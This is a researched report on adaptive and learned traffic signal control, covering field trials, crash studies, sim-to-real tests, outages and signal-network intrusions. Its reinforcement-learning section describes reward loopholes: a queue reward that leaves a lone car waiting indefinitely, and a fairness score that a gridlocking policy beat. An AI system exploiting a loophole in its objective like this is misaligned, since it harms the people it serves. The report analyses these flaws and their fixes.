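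Before Surtrac, eight of the nine junctions ran coordinated plans in the rush hours, which engineers had optimised with commercial software and installed in early 2011. For the rest of the day, these eight ran as ordinary actuated signals without coordination. The ninth had a single fixed plan. Surtrac cut travel time most at midday, by 33%, when it replaced uncoordinated control. Part of that gain probably came from coordination, which a good midday plan could also have provided. In the afternoon rush, when Surtrac replaced coordinated plans, it cut travel time by 23%.

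The team drove the full set of routes only three times in each period under each method, plus one extra Friday run. Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, which should have made Surtrac's task harder, but other conditions may also have changed over the three-month gap. In each of the morning, afternoon and evening periods, at least one measure got worse on four of the 12 routes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* notes that the old plans had generally favoured these routes. The reported 21% cut in emissions was calculated from fuel use, not measured directly.

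A larger study, *Before and After-Implementation Studies of Advanced Signal Control Technologies in Florida* (Elefteriadou, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2019), covered eight corridors with two other commercial systems, InSync and SynchroGreen. Travel time fell by an average of 9.4%. Queues shortened by 16% on the main roads but grew by 17% on the side streets, where the number of vehicles getting through hardly changed. In Gainesville, the adaptive system made traffic worse, and the agency removed it. In an earlier trial in Omaha, Nebraska, travel time, delay and stops increased under a system called SPOT, according to FHWA.

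### Switching the system off and on

In a before-and-after study, researchers can confuse the effect of new signals with the effects of new shops, roadworks or a change of season. They can reduce this risk by switching an installed system off and then on again, which shortens the time between measurements. Martin and Stevanovic, at the University of Utah, did this with SCATS in Park City, a ski resort with 14 signals. They ran conventional plans for one week in September 2007 and SCATS for the next, and collected more than 500 timed drives.

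SCATS reduced travel time by 7.6% in the weekday morning peak and 3.9% in the afternoon. The weekend reduction of 1.9% was not statistically significant. On side streets, drivers going straight waited about 2 seconds less, while those turning left waited about 1 second more. Utah's transport department owned the system and paid for the study, but the conventional timings used as the baseline were hard to beat because the department's technicians had been adjusting them regularly.

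*Comparison of Before–After Versus Off–On Adaptive Traffic Control Evaluations* (Kergaye, Stevanovic and Martin, 2009) found that SCATS showed a less distinct advantage over the "before" data than over the data collected with SCATS switched off. The researchers had collected the "before" data two years earlier for the before-and-after study they originally planned, and the town had since added two signals and made other changes to the network. The "before" and "off" measurements behaved consistently only 62.5% of the time, so the design of the trial affected its conclusion.

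FHWA found negligible differences in average travel time between adaptive and coordinated control in a network of six junctions around Power Road, but the average could not show changes in reliability or in how green time was shared. GPS drives showed that journeys became more reliable in one direction along the road and less reliable in the other, although the city wanted good coordination both ways. Adaptive control did share green time more evenly among the movements at one junction, which was one of its design aims.

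Such tests remain uncommon, partly because the public may think it foolish to turn off equipment that the city has just bought. Kelowna in Canada intends to run one every year. The city's *We just saved residents 20,000 hours* (2026) reports that waiting on one road fell by 37% and that vehicles saved an average of about 8 seconds at each junction. If both figures describe the same junctions, the average wait fell from about 22 seconds to 14. The city has not yet published its full comparison.

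### Pedestrians and crashes

Most of these trials measured drivers' time. In central Glasgow, 29 of the 40 junctions had pedestrian phases, but the survey timed only cars. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018) describes a project to add pedestrian-friendly features to Surtrac. *Federal Way's Adaptive Traffic Control System*, a presentation by the City of Federal Way, Washington, lists shorter pedestrian waits as an expected benefit. It reports that delay fell by 10% on main roads and 0.8% on side streets, but gives no figure for pedestrians.

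Researchers have studied crashes more closely. They usually report a crash modification factor, which is the number of crashes with the new equipment divided by the number expected without it. A factor of 0.83 means 17% fewer crashes. Cities may install equipment after an unusually bad year, so crashes may fall afterwards just because they return to their usual level. Many studies therefore use the empirical Bayes method, which combines a junction's own crash history with the number expected at similar junctions.

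The findings still conflict. *Estimation of the Safety Effects of an Adaptive Traffic Signal Control System* (Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports a crash modification factor of 0.83, or 17% fewer crashes, at 47 junctions in Virginia. *Estimating safety effects of adaptive signal control technology* (2018) gives factors for Surtrac and InSync of 0.87 for all crashes and 0.64 for those causing death or injury. *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control* (Tang, Gayah and Donnell) reports no statistically significant effect. *Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (Avelar and colleagues, 2021) reports 13.3% fewer crashes in Virginia but no evidence of an overall change in Florida and Texas, although rear-end crashes there fell sharply.

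Fewer stops on the main road could plausibly prevent rear-end crashes, and the evidence for this is more consistent than the evidence for a general safety benefit, which remains uncertain. Federal Way's 28.6% fall in collisions, for example, comes from a simple before-and-after comparison in a single city.

### Why agencies switch adaptive control off

The US National Academies surveyed 45 agencies and found that most adaptive systems installed over the previous 20 years were still running, and that 73% of users would install the same one again. About 90% of agencies with at least 50 adaptive junctions would do so, compared with only 47% of agencies with fewer. According to the survey, this is because larger installations attract more money, trained staff and attention from vendors.

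The few agencies that had turned systems off gave as reasons badly placed detectors, hardware and software problems, a lack of benefit, or a conflict with the signals on motorway slip roads. In one case, budget cuts and staff changes coincided with construction work that removed many detectors. Another agency kept its system but returned most junctions to ordinary coordinated control. High cost was the most common reason for not expanding a system, followed by a shortage of signal staff.

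With adaptive control, staff supervise signals continually instead of retiming them periodically. Agencies in the survey spent less on physical maintenance than with conventional signals, but they needed more engineers who understood the software. One agency complained that the system's decisions were hard to explain, even though engineers had written its rules. Florida's agencies recommended at least five days of training, and Federal Way advises others to plan for an engineer, a signal technician and named substitutes.

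Detectors also need constant attention. In one study, the Oregon Department of Transportation had performance problems with more than half of the wire loops and recommended continually monitoring their condition. One agency in the National Academies survey used microwave detectors on about half its links to save money, but they proved extremely unreliable.

### What a short trial misses

Trials that last a week or two usually miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once a year on average has about a 4% chance of appearing in a two-week survey. The SCOOT researchers also discarded periods with widespread signal failures, major processions or severe congestion after an accident. That was sensible for comparing normal performance, but it removed the data that would have shown how the system performed in abnormal conditions.

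Drivers may also change their routes. On Foleshill Road, traffic in the evening peak was about 4% heavier during the SCOOT survey than under fixed plans. A survey of only the controlled streets cannot show whether such extra traffic came from neighbouring roads, or whether those roads became quieter or busier as a result. FHWA found that many studies measured only end-to-end journeys along the main road and made few observations on side streets.

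*Perception-Based Adaptive Traffic Management and Data Sharing* (Frisbie, Sines and colleagues, 2025) scaled up early results to 48 junctions in Colorado Springs and forecast more than $10 million in savings over ten years. FHWA warns that such forecasts usually assume a constant advantage over the old timings, although most agencies would have retimed their signals during those years anyway.

Developers ran several of the most influential trials. SCOOT's designers worked with the companies that would sell it, and New South Wales, which developed SCATS, conducted that system's first street trial. Stephen Smith, who led the work on Surtrac, founded the company that commercialised it. The SCOOT and Surtrac reports include unfavourable results, such as those at Spon End and on the slower routes in Pittsburgh. But a developer has little reason to publish a trial that fails completely. Gainesville's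 failure is on record because Florida's transport department commissioned a study that covered all eight corridors, whatever the outcome.

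## Reinforcement learning for traffic signals in simulation and on the street

Learned control exists mainly in simulators, and the best-documented street trials in Europe and the United States cover a few dozen junctions at most. The simulated results often look much better than anything SCOOT or SCATS achieved on the street, but they depend heavily on how researchers set up the problem and which baseline they chose.

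### One junction as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning treats a junction as a Markov decision process. The state s is what the controller measures, such as the number of cars queueing on each approach. The action a is its next choice of lights, and the reward r is a number that scores the result. The traffic then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

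r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (Song, Eder and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest setup possible. Every 17 seconds, the controller either keeps the current green or switches to the other road. Switching takes 2 seconds of amber, which leaves 15 seconds of green before the next decision. The reward is minus the total queue length.

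Suppose the main road has green and no queue, and four cars are waiting on the side street. Six cars arrive on the main road every 17 seconds, nobody else arrives on the side street, queues discharge one car every 2 seconds, and γ is 0.9. If the controller switches, the side street clears but six cars queue on the main road. The controller then switches back. In 15 seconds of green, 7.5 cars leave on average and six more arrive, so 4.5 remain. Another interval of green cuts the queue to 2, and the one after that clears it. The total reward is

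−6 − (0.9 × 4.5) − (0.81 × 2) = −11.67

If the controller waits one more interval before switching, it first receives a reward of −4 for the four queueing cars, and the total is −4 + 0.9 × (−11.67), or −14.5. It should therefore switch now.

A real controller cannot calculate this sum, because future arrivals are unknown. Song and colleagues, like Kwesiga and colleagues, trained two neural networks with a method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The actor network holds the policy, and the critic network estimates V(s), the total reward to expect from each state. After each action, the program calculates the advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the new state. If the critic had estimated −14 for the starting state above and −6.3 for the state after the switch, the advantage of switching would be −6 − 5.67 + 14, or 2.33. The switch turned out better than the critic predicted, so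 training makes it more likely in that state. PPO also discourages large changes to the policy. In Kwesiga and colleagues' version, moving an action's probability more than 20% from its old value in one update brings no further gain in the training objective.

### How a queue reward can starve a side street

Suppose only one car is waiting on the side street. The penalty for switching is still 11.67, because it comes from the main road. Leaving the car there adds a penalty of 1 per interval, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, if it waits forever. The best policy under this reward therefore never gives that car a green. If a second car joins it, the penalty for waiting forever doubles to 20 and the lights change.

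This behavior comes from the reward and the discounting, not from a failure in training. Total queue length counts one car that waits ten minutes the same as ten cars that wait one minute each, and discounting gives almost no weight to the later part of a long wait. With γ at 0.99, the penalty would be 100 for leaving the car forever and about 12.4 for switching, so the controller would give the car a green light. Kwesiga and colleagues used 0.99 and a reward based on delay, and they found only a mild version of the problem. When they tested their best policy on unfamiliar traffic, two left turns with 60 vehicles an hour had slightly longer delays than under actuated control.

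A firm limit on waiting time prevents long waits more reliably than a better reward does. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) simulated a junction in Kuwait where the policy chooses only the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds. The four phases always run in the same order, each followed by 3 seconds of yellow, so no approach waits more than 192 seconds between greens, whatever the policy has learned.

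Rewards for fairness can also have loopholes. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for learned signal control, at first scored fairness by comparing how many vehicles from each approach had got through the junction. In gridlock, hardly any vehicles get through from any approach, so the counts are nearly equal, and a policy that had gridlocked the junction scored better than one that shared green time fairly. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for waiting time.

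### Simulated comparisons with ordinary signals

Many studies compare learned control only with fixed plans. Kwesiga and colleagues used a stronger baseline, actuated control with timings they had optimised for each test. On the traffic pattern it was trained on, the learned controller cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement.

The researchers then changed where the traffic came from and where it was going. On the least familiar pattern, a policy trained on a single pattern did worse than actuated control for eastbound through and left-turning traffic. A policy trained on three patterns beat actuated control on most movements, but its training took about 1,250 simulated hours to level off, compared with fewer than 500 for the single-pattern policy. The junction was hypothetical and had no right turns, and the controller had an exact count of the vehicles in every lane. The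 researchers also kept demand between about half the junction's capacity and slightly above capacity. Minimum green times largely determine the signal timings in lighter traffic, and maximum green times do in heavier traffic, so a better controller would have little left to decide.

Alsaqabi simulated traffic using volumes from sensors under the road at a real junction. Over a simulated day, average delay was 27 seconds with the learned policy, 42 with actuated control and 51 with a fixed plan. The learned policy still had the lowest delay when traffic was 15% heavier or lighter, and at weekends after training only on weekdays. But the actuated controller was a weak baseline. It set each green from the length of the queue, giving ten queueing cars 24 seconds, and lacked the passage timer of an ordinary actuated signal. The 34% improvement therefore probably overstates the gain over a well-tuned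 actuated signal.

The same study shows that the result depends heavily on the reward. The full reward counted vehicles served and subtracted penalties for queues and waiting. With both penalties removed, average delay across three levels of traffic rose from 28 seconds to 77, compared with 49 for the fixed plan. Every controller in the main experiment served almost the same number of vehicles over the day, so that count does little to distinguish good timing from bad. The policy also collected its reward once per green, and a longer green lets more cars through before the next decision without increasing the flow per hour. This may be why the simplified reward led to such poor timings.

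Song and colleagues argue that comparing controllers by travel time makes no sense once one of them can no longer keep its queues stable. They instead map each controller's capacity region, the set of traffic demands under which its queues stay stable. Their baseline was MaxPressure, a rule-based method that gives green to the movements with the largest difference between upstream and downstream queues. On a simulated road with three junctions, learned controllers kept queues stable over a substantially larger region than MaxPressure did, although they were trained at only one level of demand.

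A single controller for all three junctions gave the shortest travel times, but separate controllers, each using data from only its own junction, were only slightly slower. The team also copied one trained policy to 13 junctions in a row, spaced 700 metres apart, and 57% of vehicles drove the whole road without stopping. At a single junction, 93% of vehicles passed without stopping, so about 39% would have cleared all 13 if stops at each junction were independent. The higher figure shows that some coordination emerged even though the junctions exchanged no information. Song and colleagues did not test actuated control or coordinated fixed plans, so their result does not show that a city with decent coordination would benefit.

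All of these studies ran in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and none of them can predict crashes. Al Rafi and colleagues explain that SUMO turns would-be collisions at junctions into emergency stops, so they counted near misses instead, defined as moments when a car would hit the one in front within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed.

### What a policy loses outside its simulator

Sim2Signal measures how much worse a policy performs when conditions differ from those in training. The "street" is a second simulator, which lets the researchers change one thing at a time. They first matched the two simulators so that a policy's average travel time differed by no more than about 19 seconds between them. They then introduced four kinds of mismatch:

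- in observation, such as noisy or broken detectors
- in action, such as a delay before the lights obey, or rules that forbid some changes of phase
- in traffic behaviour, such as slower acceleration in snow
- in the reward, such as a city that cares about emissions when the policy trained only on delay

The benchmark covers 33 such settings on ten road networks in the United States, Germany and China. Performance fell under all four kinds of mismatch, and fell most when actions were delayed. Many junctions display a countdown before the lights change, so the policy's choice takes effect 20 to 60 seconds later, after the traffic has moved.

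Limited sensing caused some of the worst failures. The table gives average travel times in seconds for one of the two learned controllers at three single junctions. The detection zone is the stretch of road before the stop line where sensors can detect vehicles.

| Junction | Sensing problem | Learned policy, no problem | Learned policy, with problem | Fixed-time | MaxPressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
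| Tempe | Detection zone of 10 m | 151 | 900 | 198 | 149 |
| Bullhead City | Detection zone of 100 m | 127 | 2,333 | 183 | 123 |
| Bullhead City | Mild random errors | 127 | 369 | 183 | 144 |
| Cologne | Severe random errors | 55 | 63 | 114 | 117 |

At Bullhead City the learned policy failed with a detection zone of 100 metres, even though traffic cameras typically reach only about 60 metres and wire loops less. MaxPressure also depends on sensors, but it did well with the same detection zone. A likely reason is that its rule still makes sense with smaller numbers, whereas the neural network had not been trained on such inputs. At Cologne, however, the learned policy stayed far ahead of both alternatives despite severe errors. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact values matter less than how much the junctions differ.

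Al Rafi and colleagues also tested 18 ways to reduce the losses. Methods that estimate the missing information tended to work best. At Bullhead City, a neural network that reconstructed the true readings from the limited ones brought the travel time back from 2,333 seconds to about 127. For delayed actions, the best methods predicted what the traffic would look like when the lights changed. Only methods for delayed and forbidden actions worked everywhere. At one junction in Ingolstadt with mild sensor errors, training on randomly corrupted readings, a common precaution, raised the average travel time from 40 seconds to 108.

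An engineer therefore cannot assume that a remedy chosen from the benchmark will work at a new junction. The benchmark was also easier than a street in some ways, since it had no pedestrians or lane closures and most mismatches occurred one at a time.

### Connecting a policy to a real signal controller

Simulated signals change as soon as software commands them to, but a roadside controller normally runs its own timing plan. In *Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026) connected external software to a commercial controller in a laboratory cabinet. The controller supplied the signal states for traffic simulated in SUMO.

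The team ran the controller without a timing plan, in a mode that gives green to whichever phases have requests. In the laboratory, the software sent these requests in place of vehicle detectors, using messages defined by a US standard for roadside equipment. The software converts the policy's choice into a pair of phases, checks the pair for conflicts and sends the request. It then reads the lights every tenth of a second until they match the request, and discards any new command in the meantime. If the lights don't match within 10 seconds, it stops sending commands until another program or a person calls a recovery routine.

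The software processed a command in less than a millisecond on average. A change of phase took about 5.2 seconds, of which 5 were the yellow and all-red intervals that the controller enforces, so speed was not a problem. The experiment did not test whether any policy improved traffic.

The software checks for conflicts using a table with a 0 or 1 for each pair of phases. The paper defines a 1 as a conflict, but in the printed table a 1 marks pairs that can safely run together, including all four pairs in the experiment. This is presumably an error in the write-up, because the software would otherwise have rejected every command. On a street, the same error in the code would let conflicting requests reach the controller, and the controller's own phase rules and a separate conflict monitor would have to stop them.

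Zhang and colleagues describe their testbed as the first for this kind of control. However, the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) had already described a laboratory setup in which a max-pressure algorithm controlled signals through a commercial controller. The department also reported that nobody had yet tried max-pressure on actual signals in the United States. Max-pressure is rule-based, so part of the difficulty comes from controlling phases directly, whether or not the policy is learned.

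### Safety limits around a learned policy

Designers can remove forbidden actions from the policy's options before it chooses, as Kwesiga and colleagues do, or reject them after it chooses. In Sim2Signal, the current green continues when a change is rejected, so a policy that keeps choosing forbidden changes can hold one road at green until the maximum green time runs out. Substituting the policy's highest-ranked permitted choice gave shorter travel times than rejection alone.

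*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) applies the same kind of filter to large language models. The paper treats these models as too slow and inconsistent to control signals directly, so it uses them as advisers and checks every final action against explicit signal rules.

### Lemgo

The best-described street trial took place in Lemgo, a town in north-west Germany, where the Fraunhofer research institute equipped one junction. According to Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence*, the team built a simulation of the junction, ran measured rush-hour traffic through it and trained a neural network in it to decide when the lights should change. In the talk *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, project leader Müller (2024) gives the reward as the negative of a weighted sum of vehicle and pedestrian travel times.

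A safety layer enforced the safety and traffic rules. The team also removed some legal, efficient choices that road users would have found odd, because such preferences were hard to express in the reward. On the street, cameras and radar supplied the measurements, and a roadside computer sent the policy's choices to the controller.

Travel time fell by about 10% on average in nine comparisons with the conventional control. Each comparison lasted one to several hours, and the team chose periods with very similar traffic. Google data on vehicles up to 300 metres away also showed a reduction, so the gain did not come just from moving the queue out of the cameras' view. Nine short comparisons cannot show how the policy performs over a winter or when a camera fails.

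The project lasted 30 months and received about €1.2 million in public funding. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022) explains that the team had planned to control a street with ten sets of signals, but equipping the junctions took so much work that they managed only one. The successor, Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, covered several connected junctions in Bremerhaven between June 2024 and December 2025, but only in simulation.

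### Greater Manchester, Cambridge and Chattanooga

The British company VivaCity has put learned control on more junctions. Traffic Technology Today (2020) reported that its first junction in Greater Manchester went live early that year, and that from September the system controlled three neighbouring junctions in Salford together. Connecting Cambridgeshire lists 15 junctions in Greater Manchester over four years, a single-junction trial in Peterborough and a pilot in Cambridge. VivaCity's sensors distinguish pedestrians, cyclists and types of vehicle, so the system can prioritise particular groups. UKTIN (2023), a British telecoms innovation network, describes the control algorithm as real-time reinforcement learning. If the 2020 system already used it, Manchester may have been earlier than Lemgo, which Fraunhofer calls the world's first use of reinforcement learning at a real junction.

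VivaCity puts the average cut in journey time through a junction at 23%, while *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, a Highways News extract from the project's conference paper, gives an improvement of "up to 30%" on existing systems. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how well engineers had tuned those systems. The Cambridge result is more informative because the comparison was with a recalibrated MOVA system, a rule-based British controller for single junctions. VivaCity's chief executive said that journey times for motor traffic were similar under the two systems, and claimed better detection of pedestrians and cyclists as the benefit. A company has little reason to understate its own results, so this is fairly good evidence that learned control saved drivers little time compared with well-tuned rules at that site.

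The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Developing an Energy-Conscious Traffic Signal Control System for Optimized Fuel Consumption* describes a project on a road with 11 signals. Each junction had its own learned controller, which chose the next phase to reduce delay, stops and emissions. After extensive simulation, the team tested the system at several of these junctions. Every green had to last at least the usual minimum and long enough for pedestrians to cross. The designers initially set a maximum cycle length and a fixed order of phases as well, but these made the controller serve empty approaches. They removed both limits so that it could go straight to the phase with the most traffic. This saves time, but leaves a lone car on a side street without a limit to protect it from a long wait. The project's summary reports significant reductions in fuel use and emissions, but does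 not separate the street results from the simulated ones.

Learned control may be used more widely around the world than these trials show. Chinese cities have large signal systems that their suppliers market as AI, the best known being Alibaba's City Brain in Hangzhou. Some of these systems may use learned policies to set the lights, but the AI label alone does not establish that they do.

### Systems that only advise or forecast

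Greater Manchester also took part in Google's Green Light project. According to Salford Media's *Greater Manchester trial will use Google AI to improve traffic flow*, Google analysed traffic movements and recommended timing changes where these could reduce stop-and-go driving. The transport authority manages 2,500 sets of signals, many of which also have to give priority to buses or pedestrians. Green Light sends its recommendations to engineers rather than controlling the signals directly. Engineers may still accept a poor recommendation, but it cannot alter the signals from one minute to the next.

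SCOOT 8 AI is closer to learned control because it operates without approval of each change. However, its AI forecasts traffic and does not itself choose the green lights. A wrong forecast could lead SCOOT to prepare for a platoon that never comes. SCOOT's small steps would limit the harm if they still apply to forecast-based timings. A study of Green Light or SCOOT 8 AI would therefore provide little evidence about the risks of a policy that picks the phases itself.

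### Why so few cities use learned control

Simulation error, the explanation researchers give most often, is at most part of the explanation. Sim2Signal supports it, since some policies that worked well in training were useless with ordinary sensors. But Lemgo's policy moved from a simulator to a real junction and still reduced travel time. A city could also have a learned policy make recommendations alongside the existing controller for months before giving it control.

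Controllers designed for timing plans add cost and delay to any project, but these problems can be overcome. Surtrac has worked through ordinary controllers since 2012, and Zhang and colleagues' software needed no change to the controller's internal program.

Liability is harder to assess because technical reports contain little about it. After a crash or a complaint, an engineer can explain what an actuated signal did by pointing to a timer and the reason for its setting, but nobody can explain a neural network's decision that way from its weights. The safety limits reduce this problem for conflicting greens, since the policy cannot cause them while the limits work, but they don't help explain why a pedestrian or drivers on a side street had to wait so long.

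The evidence on equipment and upkeep is more direct. Lemgo's researchers labelled about 6,400 daytime images from 18 camera views to train their vehicle detector, and one wireless link between the cameras and the cabinet kept dropping out. Chattanooga's team found that 2,000 labelled images from its first junction were not enough for cameras mounted elsewhere, and ended up with 8,310. The team used one data-centre graphics processor to count vehicles at five junctions and another for three. A city that adopted learned control would also have to decide when traffic had changed enough to require retraining. Many agencies already struggle to maintain wire loops and review fixed timings. *Chat2SPaT* (2025), which describes a language-model tool for managing signal plans, notes that fixed-time control is still the most common method, mainly because of deployment cost and reliability.

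These costs matter more because the gains are small. Lemgo's 10% is within the range that rule-based adaptive systems have achieved on the street, and in Cambridge the learned controller only matched good rule-based control on drivers' journey times. High costs and small gains probably explain more of the slow adoption than simulation error does. They would also explain why agencies have hardly begun to install max-pressure control, which needs no training. The case for learned control is stronger where cameras are already in place and the existing timings are poor, or where a city wants to give priority to people whom wire loops cannot detect.

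## Outages, malfunctions and intrusions in traffic signal networks

A learned controller would depend on the same cabinets, detectors and communication links as existing signals, all of which sometimes fail. Most recorded failures only delayed drivers, because the roadside controllers kept running on their own or the lights switched to flashing. False traffic data could also make a system that is working correctly choose bad timings.

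### When the central computer stops

The computer that coordinated about 750 traffic lights in Montgomery County, Maryland, crashed just before midnight on 3 November 2009. Staff restarted it, but it crashed again by 3 a.m., and they did not reconnect all the lights until 11 p.m. on 5 November, according to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009). The lights kept changing, but without the computer they stayed on their ordinary timing instead of switching to rush-hour timing (Washington Times, 2009), which caused two days of rush-hour gridlock.

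Signal timings that work well at midday can cause long queues at 8 a.m. Suppose a main road has 40 seconds of green in an 80-second cycle at midday, and 70 seconds in a 120-second cycle in the rush hour. With a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane, each lane can carry 900 an hour on the midday plan and 1,050 on the rush-hour plan. If 1,000 an hour arrive in each lane, the rush-hour plan has enough capacity, but on the midday plan each lane's queue grows by 100 vehicles an hour and is nearly a mile long after two hours.

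County workers adjusted about 200 lights by hand, using reports from a traffic-spotting aeroplane and from bus drivers. A retired contractor helped them trace the fault to the connection between the computer and the signals, and they replaced a part. The equipment was more than 25 years old, and the county's head of traffic engineering said the cause of the failure was not worth investigating. Officials said the failure was not a safety issue, because the lights had stayed on.

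A leaky air conditioner caused another failure at about 750 junctions the following June, according to NBC Washington's *Air Conditioner the Culprit in Traffic Signal Meltdown* (2010). By then, Montgomery County had rearranged its modernisation project to replace the old system sooner. The Washington Examiner's *New Montgomery County traffic system replaces room-size computer* (2012) put the cost of the new system at $25 million. The work took nearly three years because the county had to lay new communication cables while keeping the old ones in use.

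Within weeks of the first crash, crews took a cheaper measure, fitting 200 junctions with backup equipment that keeps the lights on schedule without the central computer. They planned to fit 200 more. This addresses the weakness more directly than a newer central computer, which could also fail. The backup equipment also helps when only the cables fail. AFRO's *Traffic Signal Problems in Montgomery County* describes a storm that left 200 of the county's signals cycling normally but without coordination or rush-hour timing.

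### Lost links and bad updates

In Whangārei, New Zealand, a phone company's outage disconnected most junctions from the master SCATS computer. A local transport manager told the Northern Advocate that each set of lights would keep working independently and that drivers would notice only slightly slower changes. A similar fault did more harm at a motorway interchange in Auckland, where the signals lost their link to the control centre during the morning peak and ran on a default setting until staff rebooted the system. The NZ Transport Agency apologised to drivers in *Delays getting onto Auckland's Northwestern Motorway*. The effect of a lost link therefore depends on how well the stored timings suit the traffic at that hour.

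Signals can also lose their common clock. A 20-second offset between two signals works only if their controllers' clocks match. On 8 July 2026, a fault at the Australian phone company Telstra affected traffic lights in South Australia, according to Scimex's *Major Telstra outage hits phones, public transport, traffic lights, and card payments*. Telecompaper's *Telstra blames software defect for nationwide mobile outage* attributes the fault to the systems that synchronise time across Telstra's network. Engineers identified the fault at about 4.30 a.m. and resolved it by 4 p.m. The lights may have lost their common clock, their connection or both.

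In New York, the central connection itself caused a malfunction. The city regularly upgrades its signal software on weekend nights, and at around 5 a.m. one Saturday something interrupted the upgrade. Signals at about 600 junctions, 5% of the city's total, flashed red or went dark, according to CBS News' *Software Glitch Causes Traffic Light Trouble Across New York City*. WABC reported that the city restored them all and that nobody had reported an accident.

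A signal controller may have no working program or stored plan when it is halfway through an upgrade, whereas one that only loses its network link keeps both. This matters for learned control because a city has to send new software to its junctions each time it retrains its policy. Installing the software on a few junctions first, at a quiet hour, would limit the damage from a bad version.

Timing also helped Cobb County, Georgia, where signals on at least five roads malfunctioned shortly after 11 a.m. on a weekday in the spring school holiday. One driver saw a series of lights flashing red. Staff fixed the problem within about two hours, and a county spokeswoman told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that traffic was unusually light.

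### Faults in a single cabinet

Most malfunctions affect one junction and get no press coverage. The City of New Orleans (2026) maintains more than 400 signals, many at or beyond the end of their useful life, and began a five-to-seven-week assessment of the worst junctions in May 2026. Rainwater gets into some of the signals, and they short out and start flashing. Flashing is the correct response to such a fault, but a single storm can trigger it at several junctions at once, so drivers have to take turns on wet roads in poor visibility.

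The City of Fircrest (2025), in Washington State, set one junction to flash red on every approach because the ageing signals were no longer reliable, and planned to replace the cabinet and controls. British equipment has similar problems. The industry body ITS UK (*Stuck on Red*, 2026) warns that obsolete signal technology threatens road safety and resistance to cyberattacks, and is campaigning for the government to fund replacements.

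Repair logs often record the fix but not the cause. Austin 311's *Traffic Signal* (2025) covers a driver's report of a signal that skipped a turn and stayed red. A technician restarted the controller and the radar unit, reset the monitor and closed the case. The radar might have missed the waiting car, the controller might have skipped the phase, or the monitor might have detected a fault. In February 2026, the Arcadia Police Department announced in *Traffic Signal Outage* (2026) that signals at five junctions in the Californian city had gone dark from an unknown cause. Later that day, the department reported only that they were working again.

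These habits make conflicting greens very hard to count. If the conflict monitor stops one, the signals switch to flashing, and the log may record only a reset. If the monitor fails too, the signals keep running, and the only evidence may be two drivers who each say they had a green light. None of the outages above is known to have produced conflicting greens, but no one has published the figures needed to calculate how often such conflicts occur.

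### Cut detector cables in Britain

In May 2026, vandals cut the cables of about 200 detectors at around 50 sites in two weeks, according to Cambridgeshire County Council's *Traffic lights vandalised across the county* (2026). They hit nine junctions and crossings within 50 minutes on a bank holiday. Warwickshire County Council's *Traffic camera vandalism* attributes such vandalism to false social media claims that the detectors emit harmful radiation. A group calling itself the Blade Runners has claimed responsibility for damage that cost about £8,000 at two sets of lights, according to Lincolnshire County Council's *LCC condemns action after traffic light damage in Sleaford*. IBTimes UK's *UK Conspiracy Theorists Cut Traffic Scanner Wires Over 'Surveillance' Fears* (2026) reports that police had arrested two people in Devon by September.

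Signals with damaged detectors go back to fixed timings, which lengthens queues. The councils also warn of safety problems. One of the damaged crossings in Cambridgeshire is outside a primary school, where sensors normally help large groups of children cross safely.

The damage was still fairly mild for an attack on so many sensors, because the signals could fall back on a simpler method of control that needs no detectors. A learned controller would need the same fallback. It would also need a reliable way to detect when its data was too poor to use, particularly if vandals had cut only some of the cables at a junction.

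### Los Angeles, 2006

During a labour dispute in August 2006, two Los Angeles traffic engineers broke into the computer system that controlled the city's signals. The city had locked its engineers out because it expected a strike. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Traffic engineers admit hacking* (2008), the two admitted disconnecting four signal control boxes, and the signals took four days to return to full operation. Nobody reported an accident.

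Automotive Fleet's *Engineers Hacked L.A. Traffic System as Part of Labor Protest* reports that the hack caused extremely long red lights on the most congested approaches. One engineer's lawyer argued that his client had only restored settings that someone else had changed, according to Autoblog's *Two L.A. traffic engineers charged with sabotage* (2007). Both men later pleaded guilty to illegally accessing a city computer and received two years' probation.

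The engineers needed only about 0.1% of the system's more than 3,000 lights to cause serious congestion. They knew the network well enough to tell which junctions mattered most. A conflict monitor also does not react to a long red on a busy road, because that is a legal signal.

### An authorised test in Michigan

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) describes how a University of Michigan team, with a Michigan road agency's permission, attacked the agency's network of just under 100 traffic signals, which communicated by radio. The team found that the radio traffic was unencrypted, devices still had their factory passwords, and the controllers ran software with known weaknesses. Someone who got into the network at one point could send commands to any junction on it.

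The researchers demonstrated control of the lights at a single T-junction, although MIT Technology Review (2014) reported that they had hacked into nearly 100 lights, which was the size of the whole network. At the junction they could change the lights on command, within limits that the monitor enforced. If the controller's output included conflicting greens or yellows, or a yellow or red that was too short, the monitor took over and put the junction into its safe state. The monitor did not react to very short greens or to red on all approaches at once.

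The monitor's protection held because its list of permitted combinations was physically wired into a circuit board, where an intruder on the network could not edit it. A safety filter inside a learned controller's own program would not have this protection. Someone could still remove the monitor, but only by opening the cabinet at the roadside.

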